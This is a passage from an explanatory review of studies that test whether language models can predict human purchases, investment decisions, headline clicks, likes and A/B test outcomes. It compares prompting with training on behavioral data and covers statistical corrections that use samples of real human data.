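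The models were best at predicting brand shares. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the correlation between predicted and actual brand shares across the 12 offers was 0.96. The models were poor at predicting whether people would buy at all. About 95% of respondents said they would, and four models predicted a purchase every time, so those models could not show which offers attracted more buyers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly captured which offers led people to buy more packs, with a correlation of 0.77 between its average pack counts and the human ones. But it did not reproduce the differences between shoppers. To match the human distribution, its simulated shoppers would have had to change their purchases by 1.5 packs on average. Moon and colleagues compared this with a baseline that ignored the offer and always predicted the overall distribution of human answers. The baseline was off by 0.6 packs, less than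 any of the ten models.

A company without survey data could not use this baseline, because it is calculated from the human answers. But it shows that the models' information about the offers did not make up for the variety they lost.

This variety matters for promotions. Suppose half of shoppers buy one pack and half buy five, while every simulated shopper buys three. The average is the same, but suppose the shop now gives a free pack to anyone who buys at least two. If the offer changes nobody's behavior, the simulation predicts twice as many free packs as the shop would hand out.

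Overall, asking the models to reason first made their answers less like people's, as it did in some of the gambling tasks. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits a model to one answer. Asking for an immediate answer may therefore be better for simulating a varied group of customers.

### Simulated investors

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value sooner than shares that have lost value, which economists call the disposition effect. They measure it by dividing the proportion of winning shares sold by the proportion of losing shares sold. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and an investor who sells three of ten winners and two of ten losers has a ratio of 1.5.

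Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave invented portfolios to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them what to sell. Yee and Sharma, in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, report ratios of 0.01 to 0.21 from these experiments, compared with a human benchmark of 1.6. The benchmark is based mainly on real behavior, including a study of 163,000 trades in 10,000 brokerage accounts that found a ratio of 1.5.

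The ratio of 0.1 means that the models were ten times as likely to sell a loser as a winner. Yee and Koh describe them as more rational than people, with almost no disposition effect, but the models have a strong bias in the opposite direction. A market simulation that used them as investors would have the wrong people selling after a price change. The bias may reflect common financial advice against holding on to losing shares.

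The prompt probably contributed to this result, because the baseline version instructed the models to act as analytical investors who decide by expected value. However, describing the investor as someone who finds losses especially painful did not fix the problem, as it raised the average ratio only from 0.06 to 0.21.

Other biases were easier to produce. In the benchmark that Yee and Koh use, people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. The figure for the models was 1.12 with the analytical description and 3.00 with the loss-averse one. A researcher could probably match the human figure with a description in between, but would need to know that figure first. The method is therefore more useful for building simulations with known biases than for discovering how people behave.

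Yee and Koh argue that language models can't capture panic selling or bubbles driven by euphoria, because the models feel no fear or excitement and have no money at stake. This may explain why a model asked to act as an investor doesn't behave like one. But models might still be able to predict what investors do, since a forecaster can expect a panic without feeling it.

Yee and Koh also tested whether the biases could produce a realistic market. When given a description of an investor who believes that trends continue, the models predicted that 88% of a recent price change would continue, compared with 60% in the human benchmark. Yee and Koh put these figures into a small simulated market in which some traders follow trends and others don't. They measured momentum, the tendency of rising prices to keep rising, as the correlation between returns in nearby months. The correlation was 0.18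 with the models' figure and 0.12 with the human one, compared with 0.14 for American shares from 1965 to 1989. Without trend followers, it was 0.02.

This is weak evidence that language models can simulate a market. The traders were equations, and the language models supplied only one number, which didn't produce a better match than the human figure. A stricter test would have language models trade with one another under the same rules as people in a laboratory market, then compare prices in the two markets, including how far they rise above what the asset is worth and when they crash.

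## Predicting clicks, likes and watch time

Clicks are weaker evidence of what people value than purchases are, but they are common enough for websites to run thousands of experiments on them. These experiments allow an unusually direct comparison between models asked what people will do and models trained on what people did. The trained models are far better at predicting which headline readers will click, but their advantage shrinks or disappears for some other behaviors.

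### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, an American website whose readers came mostly from social media, used to write several headlines for each article and show each visitor one of them at random. It counted how often each headline appeared and how often people clicked on it, which gives the click rate (clicks divided by appearances). The tests ran from January 2013 to April 2015, and the company and a team of researchers announced an archive of 32,487 tests in 2019, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024). Some tests varied only the image. *LOLA* (2024), a study by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, counts 17,681 headline tests with 3.7 million clicks.

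Random assignment matters because different readers click at different rates. If Upworthy had shown one headline in the morning and another in the evening, the second might have had a higher click rate only because evening readers click more. With random assignment, the two groups of readers are alike on average, so a difference in click rates comes either from the headlines or from chance. The archive's creators later found that the randomization may have failed between June 2013 and January 2014.

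### Asking a model and training it

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, left out the tests from that period. They trained models on tests from before October 2014 and used later ones to check the predictions. From each later test, they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly. They kept the pair only if the difference was statistically significant and both headlines had appeared with the same image and opening paragraph. This left 2,892 pairs, and the model had to pick the headline with the higher click rate in each.

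One pair of headlines introduced an article about Batman's mental health. The headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%. The other said that Batman has PTSD but nobody calls him crazy, and ended with "What gives?" Its click rate was 0.27%. When asked, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, both picked the headline with the lower click rate. Qwen3-8B picked the other headline after it was trained on clicks.

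| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked, with ten solved examples | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Training raised the accuracy of the same 8B model by 33 percentage points. Model size mattered much less, since a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus by 11 points. The simple classifier also did slightly better than Opus. It converts each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning and learns which numbers go with more clicks.

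More elaborate prompting did not close the gap. Jung and An had Opus reason at length about 600 of the pairs, five times each, and took the majority answer, which was right 73.7% of the time. The ten solved examples they gave Sonnet were the earlier pairs most similar to the one it was judging, with the winning headlines identified.

The archive is public, so it may have been in the models' training data. But when Jung and An gave the untrained 8B model the first half of 600 headlines, it completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. They did not run this check on the Claude models, but memorization of the winners would have helped those models and narrowed the gap.

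### Learning from shares of clicks

The training method behind the 86.5% figure shows the model up to eight headlines from one test, labeled A, B, C and so on, and asks which one readers clicked the most. The model gives each letter a probability. Training adjusts the model to make these probabilities match each headline's share of the click rates. If headline *j* had click rate *r*ⱼ, its share is

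*q*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)

and if the model gives it the probability *p*ⱼ, the training error for that test is

error = *q*₁ ln(*q*₁/*p*₁) + *q*₂ ln(*q*₂/*p*₂) + … + *q*ₙ ln(*q*ₙ/*p*ₙ)

The error is zero when every probability equals the corresponding share, and it grows with the difference between them. In the Batman pair, the shares are 0.82 and 0.18. A model that gives each headline 50% has an error of 0.22, while one that gives the winner only 20% has an error of 0.88. Because the shares within a test always add up to 1, a model has to learn what distinguishes headlines for the same article, and learning that some articles are more popular than others doesn't reduce its error.

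Jung and An call this the pair-level objective. They compared it with a count-level objective, in which the model reads one headline at a time and predicts its number of clicks, adjusted for the article's overall appeal. The count-level objective reached 87.4%, but the difference of 0.9 points could be due to chance. Predicting each headline's click rate reached 82.7%. The choice between these methods therefore matters far less than whether the model learns from clicks at all.

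### The question-mark test

To see where models go wrong when asked to pick the winning headline, Jung and An looked at features such as length, numbers and question marks. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between which headline in a pair had more of it and which headline won. For question marks, the correlation was −0.174, meaning that a headline with a question mark tended to lose to one without. They then repeated the calculation with each model's picks in place of the real winners.

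When asked without training on clicks, the 8B model had a correlation of +0.075, which means it favored the headlines that readers clicked less. Random mistakes would move the correlation toward zero but would not reverse its sign. A version trained on clicks and asked the same question had a correlation of −0.165, close to that of real readers.

The evidence is weaker for Opus, whose correlation was −0.072. Opus was right on 72% of pairs and wrong on 28%, a difference of 44 points. If its mistakes were unrelated to question marks, its correlation should be about 44% of the real one, or −0.077, which is close to its actual correlation. But a stricter test, which compared Opus with a trained classifier made equally inaccurate, found that Opus underestimated how much question marks reduce clicks.

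Jung and An describe the model's preference for questions, when asked to choose between headlines, as a sign that it reproduces stated preferences. This is plausible, but they did not survey any people, so they can't tell whether readers asked to make the same choice would also prefer the questions. The test shows that the model's answers differ from people's behavior, but not that they differ because the model imitates what people say.

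### How far the headline result extends

All the headlines came from one English-language publisher between 2013 and 2015, and readers' tastes may have changed since. To check for such a change, Jung and An trained a model only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluated it on pairs from 2015. Its accuracy fell by 4 points, and a similar check with the simple classifier suggests that much of the loss came from having less training data. These results suggest that a two-year gap does little harm to accuracy, but they don't show what would happen over ten years.

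The archive also records only total clicks, so a model trained on it can learn how Upworthy's audience responded as a whole but not how any one reader did.

Choosing pairs with clear differences made the task easier, and a third of the later tests had no such pair. When the trained 8B model had to pick the best headline in every test, usually from about four, it was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Part of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because the top headline in a close test may have won by chance.

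Jung and An report that a fine-tuned 8B model in *LOLA* found the best headline in 46.9% of tests, compared with 46.3% for a simpler model that used numerical representations of the headlines. Fine-tuning a large model may therefore add little to a simpler method that learns from the same clicks. *LOLA* also suggests combining imperfect predictions with a live test instead of using them to replace it.

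### News, videos and likes

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other datasets. In the first, the model had to pick which of up to five headlines a reader of Microsoft's news site had clicked. The second dataset paired videos of similar length that the Chinese video app Kuaishou had shown the same user on the same day. The model had to use the captions to pick the video the user had watched to the end or for more than about 18 seconds. In the third, the model had to tell whether a short video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view.

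| Behavior | What the models saw | Guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News click | Headlines | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News click | Headlines and the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time | Captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time | Captions and the user's viewing history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes | Title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
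| Likes | Title, category and a description of four frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

For news, including up to ten headlines the reader had clicked before raised both models' accuracy by about 9 points. The trained model's small lead disappeared in a larger sample of 3,000 new cases, where the trained model was right 38.1% of the time and Sonnet 38.6%. A reader's past clicks seem to give a model that is only prompted much of what it would otherwise have to learn from other readers' behavior.

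Every method that used only captions, including the trained model, performed close to chance at predicting watch time. Captions may contain too little information about what keeps someone watching. Viewing history improved Sonnet's score by 6 points but barely helped the trained model, which apparently never learned to use it. We therefore can't tell from this dataset whether training on behavior helps predict watch time.

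Training helped most with likes, although a rule based only on a video's length was right 68.6% of the time, not far below the trained model with titles. On 200 new videos, the trained model still beat Sonnet, 78% to 58%, when both had the frame descriptions. Among the new videos that Jung and An matched for length, it led by 15 points with frame descriptions, but its 8-point lead with titles alone could have been chance.

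An earlier paper, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern for likes on Twitter. To build a test called PersuasionBench, the team formed about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days, where one got considerably more likes. According to Jung and An, GPT-4o picked the more popular tweet 60% to 62% of the time after seeing ten examples, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on like counts was right 76% to 81% of the time. The test used companies and dates that were not in the training data.

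### What engagement logs mix together

The Twitter pairs hold the account and the approximate date constant, but nobody assigned the wording at random. One tweet may have done better because it appeared on a busier day or because a popular account shared it. On news sites and video apps, a recommendation system selects what each person sees, often based on earlier predictions of what they will like, so a high click rate in the logs may reflect who saw an item as much as what was in it.

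*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) illustrates the danger with the titles of holiday rentals. Suppose guests book cheap listings 30% of the time and expensive ones 10% of the time, whatever the titles say. If 80 of 100 cheap listings and 20 of 100 expensive ones use the word "affordable", listings with the word have a booking rate of 26% and those without it 14%. The word seems to nearly double bookings, although it has no effect. Price is a confounder, meaning it influences both the wording and the outcome. A model trained on these records to write successful titles might advertise a luxury villa as affordable.

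Loghmani showed that training can strengthen such a false pattern. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the edited data. A model that learned to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers, about the same share as in the data. A model that learned to prefer higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%, even though the greeting had nothing to do with an answer's quality.

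Ordinary logs can still be useful. Loghmani used Upworthy's archive to imitate the logs of a company that has never run a test, by keeping one headline from each test and discarding the rest. A model trained on these logs scored 0.74 at telling better headlines from worse ones, where guessing gives 0.5, while a model trained on the full tests scored 0.82. Part of the difference may be because the first model had only about a quarter as many headlines.

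A company that has measured a confounder can estimate its effect and subtract it before training. Loghmani tried this with simulated sports headlines, where both positive wording and mentioning a popular team raised the score. In the harder of two versions, popular teams also tended to have gloomier headlines. A model trained on the raw scores wrote headlines with an average positivity of 0.49, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.45. With the correction, the average was 0.85, close to the 0.88 that came from rewarding positivity directly. But companies often don't know or can't measure everything that affects clicks, so random tests remain more reliable.

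### Panels of simulated readers

A company without click data might hope to get better predictions from a language model by prompting it to play a varied group of readers. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tested this on 190 Upworthy tests with clear winners. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 rated how likely a reader was to click each headline, giving 30 ratings as a generic reader and 30 as a panel of ten personas based on American social-media users.

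The panel did worse. With Gemini, its top-rated headline was the real winner in 39.1% of tests, compared with 54.8% for the generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. The generic reader was still more accurate after Maiorano removed the tests from the period of faulty randomization. Demographic profiles also made predictions less accurate in the Prolific survey study.

The panel did better than the generic reader at predicting which titles for the same image would get the most favorable votes on Reddit (40.3% versus 30.2%). That comparison did not use random assignment, and the records of how the predictions were collected are incomplete. Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in tools that simulate audiences, does not settle why the personas helped in one case and hurt in the other.

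A persona should help most when a model predicts one person's reaction. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models could use personal profiles to predict how 1,511 Serbian adults said they would react to 56 invented social media posts. The reactions are stated preferences, since nobody reacted to a post on a real platform.

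When the only options were like and dislike, people chose like 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best language model, was right 67.0% of the time, less often than a rule that always predicts like. That rule never identifies a dislike, so Bojić and colleagues used a correlation measure that scores it 0 and perfect prediction 1. GPT-5.2 scored about 0.30, and a simple classifier based on the words in the profile and the post scored 0.36. The classifier had the advantage of training on the same people's reactions to other posts, so this is another case of a simple trained method beating a much larger model that was only prompted.

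Detailed profiles hardly improved GPT-5.2's predictions compared with basic demographic facts. The tone of the post mattered more. GPT-5.2 was right about 72% of the time on positive posts and 61% on negative ones.

### Simulated users who do too much

In an earlier part of the same study, people could also ignore a post, and they did so 30% of the time. The models predicted this only 17% of the time, and predicted far too many dislikes and comments. Models that predict a shopper's next action also underestimate how often people leave.

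*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* tested models on three months of records from 200 Kuaishou users. The records contain 2.1 million interactions across videos, live streams, shopping, search and customer service chats. Given a user's history and the current situation, a model had to predict what the user did, such as whether they liked a video and how long they watched it.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 11 models, scored 44.6 out of 100 overall. Three people who studied the same kind of records scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks. They were not experts on the users and sometimes missed relevant details in the long histories, so a better method could probably score higher than they did.

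Users took actions such as liking or sharing less than 10% of the time, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash consistently overestimated their engagement, by 40% to 60%. In customer service conversations, simulated users were mostly neutral or pleasant, while real users were often angry and blunt.

The simulated users were also too alike, and the study describes the result as a "positive average person". It compared how much each person's behavior varied over time with how much people differed from one another. The ratio was 0.29 for real users, so each person was fairly consistent and clearly different from the rest. For simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87, so two users differed from each other only a little more than one user differed from one period to another.

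A user's own history did help. When the researchers removed it, Qwen3-235B's score for predicting whether a user would take an action fell from 0.67 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Another user's history was no better than none. But raising the limit on how much of a user's history the models could read from 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to 128,000 did not consistently improve predictions. The models can therefore use information about an individual, but they still predict that people will be more active and more alike than they really are.

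### Missing knowledge or unexpressed knowledge

A language model asked to predict clicks might do badly because it lacks information about what attracts readers, or because it has that information but its answers don't reflect it. If the second explanation is right, better prompts or a way of reading the model's internal activity could replace much of the behavioral data that companies now need.

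Jung and An found the best evidence for unexpressed knowledge by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of the unchanged 8B model as it read the headlines. The classifier picked the winner 81.3% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the model's own answers, so the internal activity contains most of the information needed to predict the winner. But the classifier learned from thousands of real results which parts of that information predict clicks. The model may represent a headline's tone, topic and punctuation without having learned what readers prefer.

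The wording of the question also affects accuracy, and role-play seems to keep models from predicting as well as they can. When Jung and An asked which headline had the higher click rate instead of which one the model would click as a reader, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0% for the 8B model and from 51.1% to 61.4% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Maiorano's results fit this pattern, since GPT-4.1 could find the winner more often than it did when playing the ten personas.

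Other results suggest that knowledge is missing from the 8B model. If its answers contained the right information in a distorted form, a simple correction should recover it. Jung and An used thousands of solved pairs to fit such a correction to the probabilities the model gave when asked both questions, but accuracy reached only 56.1%. Full training gave 77.8% accuracy with a quarter of the training tests, 84.5% with half and 86.5% with all of them. A model that already contained the knowledge and only had to learn to express it would probably need fewer examples. The trained model with 0.6 billion parameters also beat Opus, which must contain far more knowledge about people in general but had not been trained on this audience's clicks.

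Both explanations are probably partly right, but missing knowledge of how this particular audience responds seems to account for more of the gap. Post-training can't explain the 8B model's failure, because it was a base model. A better test would be to train a model on one publisher's headline experiments and have it predict the results of another's. Most of the improvement should carry over to the second publisher if training mainly helps the model express general knowledge about readers, but should disappear if the model mainly learns what one audience likes.

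## Correcting simulated experiments with human data

A company that can't train a model on thousands of past tests may still find an inaccurate simulation useful. If it also records what a small sample of real people do, it can estimate the simulation's error and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a shop simulates 100,000 of its customers, and 12% of them buy a new product in the simulation. The shop then offers the product to 1,000 of these customers, chosen at random. Each person in this matched sample has both a simulated and a real outcome. In the sample, 11% bought the product in the simulation, but only 4% bought it in reality. The simulation seems to be 7 points too high, so the corrected purchase rate is 12% − 7% = 5%.

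If *S* is a person's simulated outcome and *Y* is their real one, the general formula is

estimate = average of *S* over all simulated people + average of (*Y* − *S*) over the matched sample

The estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is. Because the shop chose the matched sample at random, the average of *S* in that sample differs from the average of *S* over everyone only by chance. These two averages cancel, leaving the average of *Y*.

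We can also write this sum as 4% + (12% − 11%) = 5%. Here the purchase rate comes from the human data, and the simulation only corrects for chance differences between the matched sample and the whole customer base. The sample had a slightly smaller share of simulated buyers than the customer base, so it probably had a slightly smaller share of real buyers too.

### How much the simulation adds

The corrected estimate can be less precise than the human data alone. If *n* people are in the matched sample and *N* are simulated, its standard error is given by

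(standard error)² = variance of (*Y* − *S*) / *n* + variance of *S* / *N*

With 100,000 simulated customers, the second term is negligible. An estimate from the human data alone has a squared standard error equal to the variance of *Y* divided by *n*, so the simulation helps only if its error varies less from person to person than the real outcome does. The correction removes any error that is the same for everyone.

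In the example, 40 of the 1,000 matched customers bought the product, so the human data alone give a rate of 4% with a standard error of 0.62 points. Suppose the 110 simulated buyers include all 40 real ones. The simulation is still wrong about 70 people, and the corrected estimate of 5% has a standard error of 0.81 points, so the shop would have got a more precise estimate from the human data alone.

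It would do better still to give the simulation less weight, by multiplying the adjustment by a number *w*:

estimate = 4% + *w* × (12% − 11%)

The best weight, *w*, is the difference in real purchase rates between the simulated buyers and the other customers. Of the 110 simulated buyers, 36% bought the product, and none of the other customers did, so *w* is 0.36. The estimate becomes 4.36% with a standard error of 0.51 points, about as precise as data from 1,500 customers without a simulation. If simulated buyers were no more likely to buy than other customers, the best weight would be zero and the simulation would not make the estimate more precise.

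With the best weight and a very large simulation, *n* people give an estimate as precise as *n* / (1 − *r*²) people would without the simulation, where *r* is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. The digital twins in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.197. At that correlation, 1,000 people with the simulation would give the same precision as 1,040 without it.

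Gains in practice have also been modest. The blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) reports that the few demonstrations with data from human participants showed gains of up to about 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. It attributes the small gains partly to noise in human behavior.

According to a summary by WPP, an advertising company, Lappas and Filippas's 2026 review of 100 studies found that combining simulated and human data was the most reliable approach. Some of the studies needed 20% to 30% fewer participants, and one method reduced the human data needed by up to 80%. The 15% gain amounts to a smaller reduction, about 13% fewer participants. The reduction depends on the correlation, which a company can estimate from its own matched sample.

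A company could also use its human data without a language model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a language model's value by the number of human records that a conventional machine-learning method needs to match the model's accuracy. If that number is 200 and the company has 300 suitable records, it may not need the language model's predictions.

### What the human sample must record

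Prediction-powered estimation corrects a simulation toward the outcome measured in the human sample. Suppose the shop had asked the 1,000 customers whether they would buy the product, and 10% had said yes. The original formula would give 12% + (10% − 11%) = 11%. This is a reasonable estimate of how many customers would say yes, but it is more than twice the 5% estimated from real purchases. Asking more customers would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't correct the forecast of purchases, because the answers would still contain the gap between what customers say and what they do.

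The human sample also has to cover the comparison the shop wants to make. If the shop tests two versions of a product page and subtracts the same 7 points from both simulated purchase rates, the simulated difference between the pages doesn't change. To correct the difference, the shop has to measure real purchases from each page.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why high accuracy doesn't remove this problem. Suppose half the people in each of two political groups donate to a charity, and a model predicts 90% of the decisions in each group correctly. In one group, all its mistakes are non-donors it predicts will donate, and in the other, they are all donors it predicts won't. The model then predicts donation rates of 60% and 40%, a difference of 20 points, although the actual rates are the same.

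Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%. The same can happen in an experiment if a model's errors differ between the versions being compared, as they did in the climate experiments that Li and Ji simulated.

Researchers can avoid the bias by correcting each version with its own human data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives estimates of treatment effects that are right on average when researchers have predictions for all participants and real outcomes for only some. But a company that collects real outcomes for both versions is already running a small experiment, and the simulation only makes it more precise. A shop needs roughly 25,000 customers per version to have an 80% chance of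 detecting a rise in its purchase rate from 4% to 4.5%. A 15% gain in precision would reduce the number to about 22,000 per version.

### Simulating A/B tests

A/B tests, such as Upworthy's headline tests, are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product or message. Companies would save far more if a simulation could predict the results without new human data. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) tested this on 67 past comparisons of marketing designs at a large online shop. Most of the real effects on click rates were small, and about a third of the comparisons had been inconclusive.

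For each comparison, Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, simulated 1,000 of the customers who had taken part. They gave a general-purpose language model a profile of each customer's behavior, showed it both versions in random order, and asked whether the customer would click. In one illustrative pair, one banner offers free shipping on orders over $25 and the other offers members a 20% discount. Showing both versions to the same simulated customer, which a real test can't do, reduced the standard errors by a factor of about 2.4.

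The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting that the new version would do better. The real tests were so noisy that repeating one would give the same direction only 69% of the time. Even someone who knew every true direction would therefore match the recorded results at most about 81% of the time.

Hut and Masoero don't consider the simulation's 70% accuracy clear evidence that it can distinguish good designs from bad ones, partly because it tended to predict improvements and most of the real effects were positive. That tendency alone could not have raised its accuracy above 57%. But the remaining 13 points are only about twice the standard error of 6 points, so some or all of them could be due to chance.

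Other measures were less favorable. One compares the simulation's probability that the new version is better with the probability implied by the real test. The simulation scored 0.70, while giving every test a probability of 50% would have scored 0.75. Hut and Masoero also classified each test by whether the new version should be launched, was harmful or had an inconclusive result. The simulation's classification matched the one from the real data 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

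The simulation also exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. Hut and Masoero suggest that a model asked to choose in a customer's place reacts more decisively than customers do when little is at stake. Hullman and colleagues report a similar problem in the psychology experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou simulated, where models produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases in which people had shown none.

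### What calibration can and cannot fix

Hut and Masoero reduced the exaggeration by using records of what the same customers did before each test. They simulated that earlier period and fitted a curve that converts simulated activity into an estimate of real activity. They then applied the curve to the simulated test results. In the 16 comparisons where they tried this, the squared error, excluding error due to noise in the real tests, fell by a factor of about 77, so the typical error became about nine times smaller.

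This calibration uses real behavior, but only from before the test, when nobody had seen the new version. It can therefore correct how active the simulated customers are, but it can't show how real customers react to a change. Suppose customers who clicked in the simulation really clicked 3% of the time, and the others 1%. If the model answers only yes or no, calibration replaces each simulated click with a 3% chance of clicking and each simulated non-click with a 1% chance. This shrinks a simulated effect of 10 percentage points to 0.2 points but doesn't change which version is ahead.

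Forecasting no effect in every test would also remove the exaggeration. Hut and Masoero don't report how calibration compares with that forecast, so the 77-fold improvement doesn't show that the calibrated simulation is useful for choosing between designs.

### Why other simulated tests look better

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the e-commerce company Shopify, in which simulated shoppers browse working online stores. Each store's records determine what its simulated shoppers look for, how they shop and how many of them intend to buy. For 20 stores that had changed their design, the system correctly predicted 69% of the time whether shoppers would add products to their carts more or less often. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.27 when the store's own shopper profiles were replaced with profiles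 from similar stores.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) built 935 personas from online shoppers' records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona, saw both versions of a design, and rated each from 1 to 10. It predicted the better version in 75% of tests that measured clicks and 80% of tests that measured subscriptions.

| Study | Real comparisons | Selection | Direction correct |
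|---|---|---|---|
| Hut and Masoero | 67 randomized, clicks | Inconclusive results included | 70% |
| Castelo and colleagues | 20 before and after a redesign, cart additions | Measurable differences only | 69% |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 randomized, clicks | Ambiguous results removed | 75% |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 randomized, subscriptions | Ambiguous results removed | 80% |

The selection of tests could explain much of the difference between the two Amazon studies. Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 tests and kept 40 whose effects were clearly positive, clearly negative or clearly negligible. They also found that their method was more accurate on public ratings of books, jokes and films when the real difference was larger. If a simulation is right on 80% of 40 clear tests but only half of 50 close ones, its accuracy over all 90 is 63%. A company can't remove the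 close tests in advance, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

With only 20 tests, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is also about 10 points, and a coin flip would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. Castelo et al. and Benomar et al. mainly compare their full systems with simpler versions. These comparisons show which parts help, but not whether the systems do better than always predicting that the new version will win. That rule could do well, since companies usually test changes they expect to be improvements.

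SimGym's redesigns were not randomized either, so a sale or a change of season could have affected the real results. Castelo and colleagues removed stores where they saw signs of such effects. Any they missed would more likely have lowered SimGym's score than raised it, because the simulated shoppers had no information about them.

Benomar and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the method. When the model rated each version separately instead of seeing both together, its accuracy on clicks was 40%. Across all 40 tests, Sonnet was right 78% of the time with the best format, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 60% of the time with the same format. The 78% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared the formats on the same tests they used to report the final accuracy.

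Both Amazon studies suggest using simulations to screen out weak ideas before a real test. For this, a simulation only has to predict the direction of an effect correctly. But Hut and Masoero point out that screening may discard versions that would have helped customers whom the model represents poorly, such as people who rarely visit the shop. Later tests won't reveal these mistakes, because they won't include the discarded versions.

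### When past tests can calibrate a new one

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when a company could use human data from old tests to predict the result of a new one. The company first uses the old tests to learn how the model's predictions relate to real behavior. For instance, it may find that headlines with a predicted click rate of 2% usually get 1.2%. It then corrects the model's predictions for both versions in the new test and takes the difference.

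This gives the true effect if two conditions hold. One is surrogacy, which means that once the company knows the model's prediction and the customer's characteristics, knowing which version the customer saw doesn't help predict what they will do. Surrogacy fails if, for example, a model predicts a click rate of 1% for each of two headlines, but readers avoid one of them because it is a question. Calibration then converts both predictions into the same rate, so the estimated effect is zero. It can't recover the real difference because it can only rescale effects that the model predicts.

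The other condition, comparability, requires the translation to be the same in the new test as in the old data. It could fail if a publisher learned the translation from readers who came through Facebook and applied it to newsletter subscribers.

Random variation in the model's answers can also make calibration underestimate effects. If answers to the same question vary as much as the model's average predictions vary between headlines, a simple linear calibration based on one answer per headline recovers only half the effect. Averaging ten answers per headline raises this to 91%.

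Persson and colleagues at Spotify tested the method on 417 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy archive in which only one headline was a question. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini estimate each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the estimates.

| Estimate | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of the real effect |
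|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Boosted trees and random forests are calibration methods that don't assume a straight-line relationship. Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap with the real effect, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. But both estimates are still about a third too small, so the test can't distinguish full from partial recovery.

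GPT-4o-mini underestimated this effect, while the simulated customers in Hut and Masoero's study exaggerated theirs, possibly because GPT-4o-mini estimated a click rate for the whole audience and the other model made a decision for each customer separately. Simulated effects aren't always too large, so a company can't correct them all by shrinking them by the same factor.

The Upworthy test was also a favorable case, because the calibration could use thousands of other headlines by the same publisher, some of them also questions. A company testing an unfamiliar kind of change has no such data, although that is when a simulation would save the most. Past tests can show that surrogacy failed for earlier changes, but not that it holds for a new one.

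Persson and colleagues therefore recommend considering a small human pilot of the new version. Skipping the pilot makes sense only if it would cost more than the expected loss from launching the wrong version. A large enough pilot is an ordinary A/B test.

Even a good prediction of clicks may not be enough, because companies often care more about whether people are still customers a year later. The simulation would then have to predict clicks, and clicks would have to predict whether customers stay. Human data on clicks can correct only the first of these predictions.

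## AI raters in place of human raters

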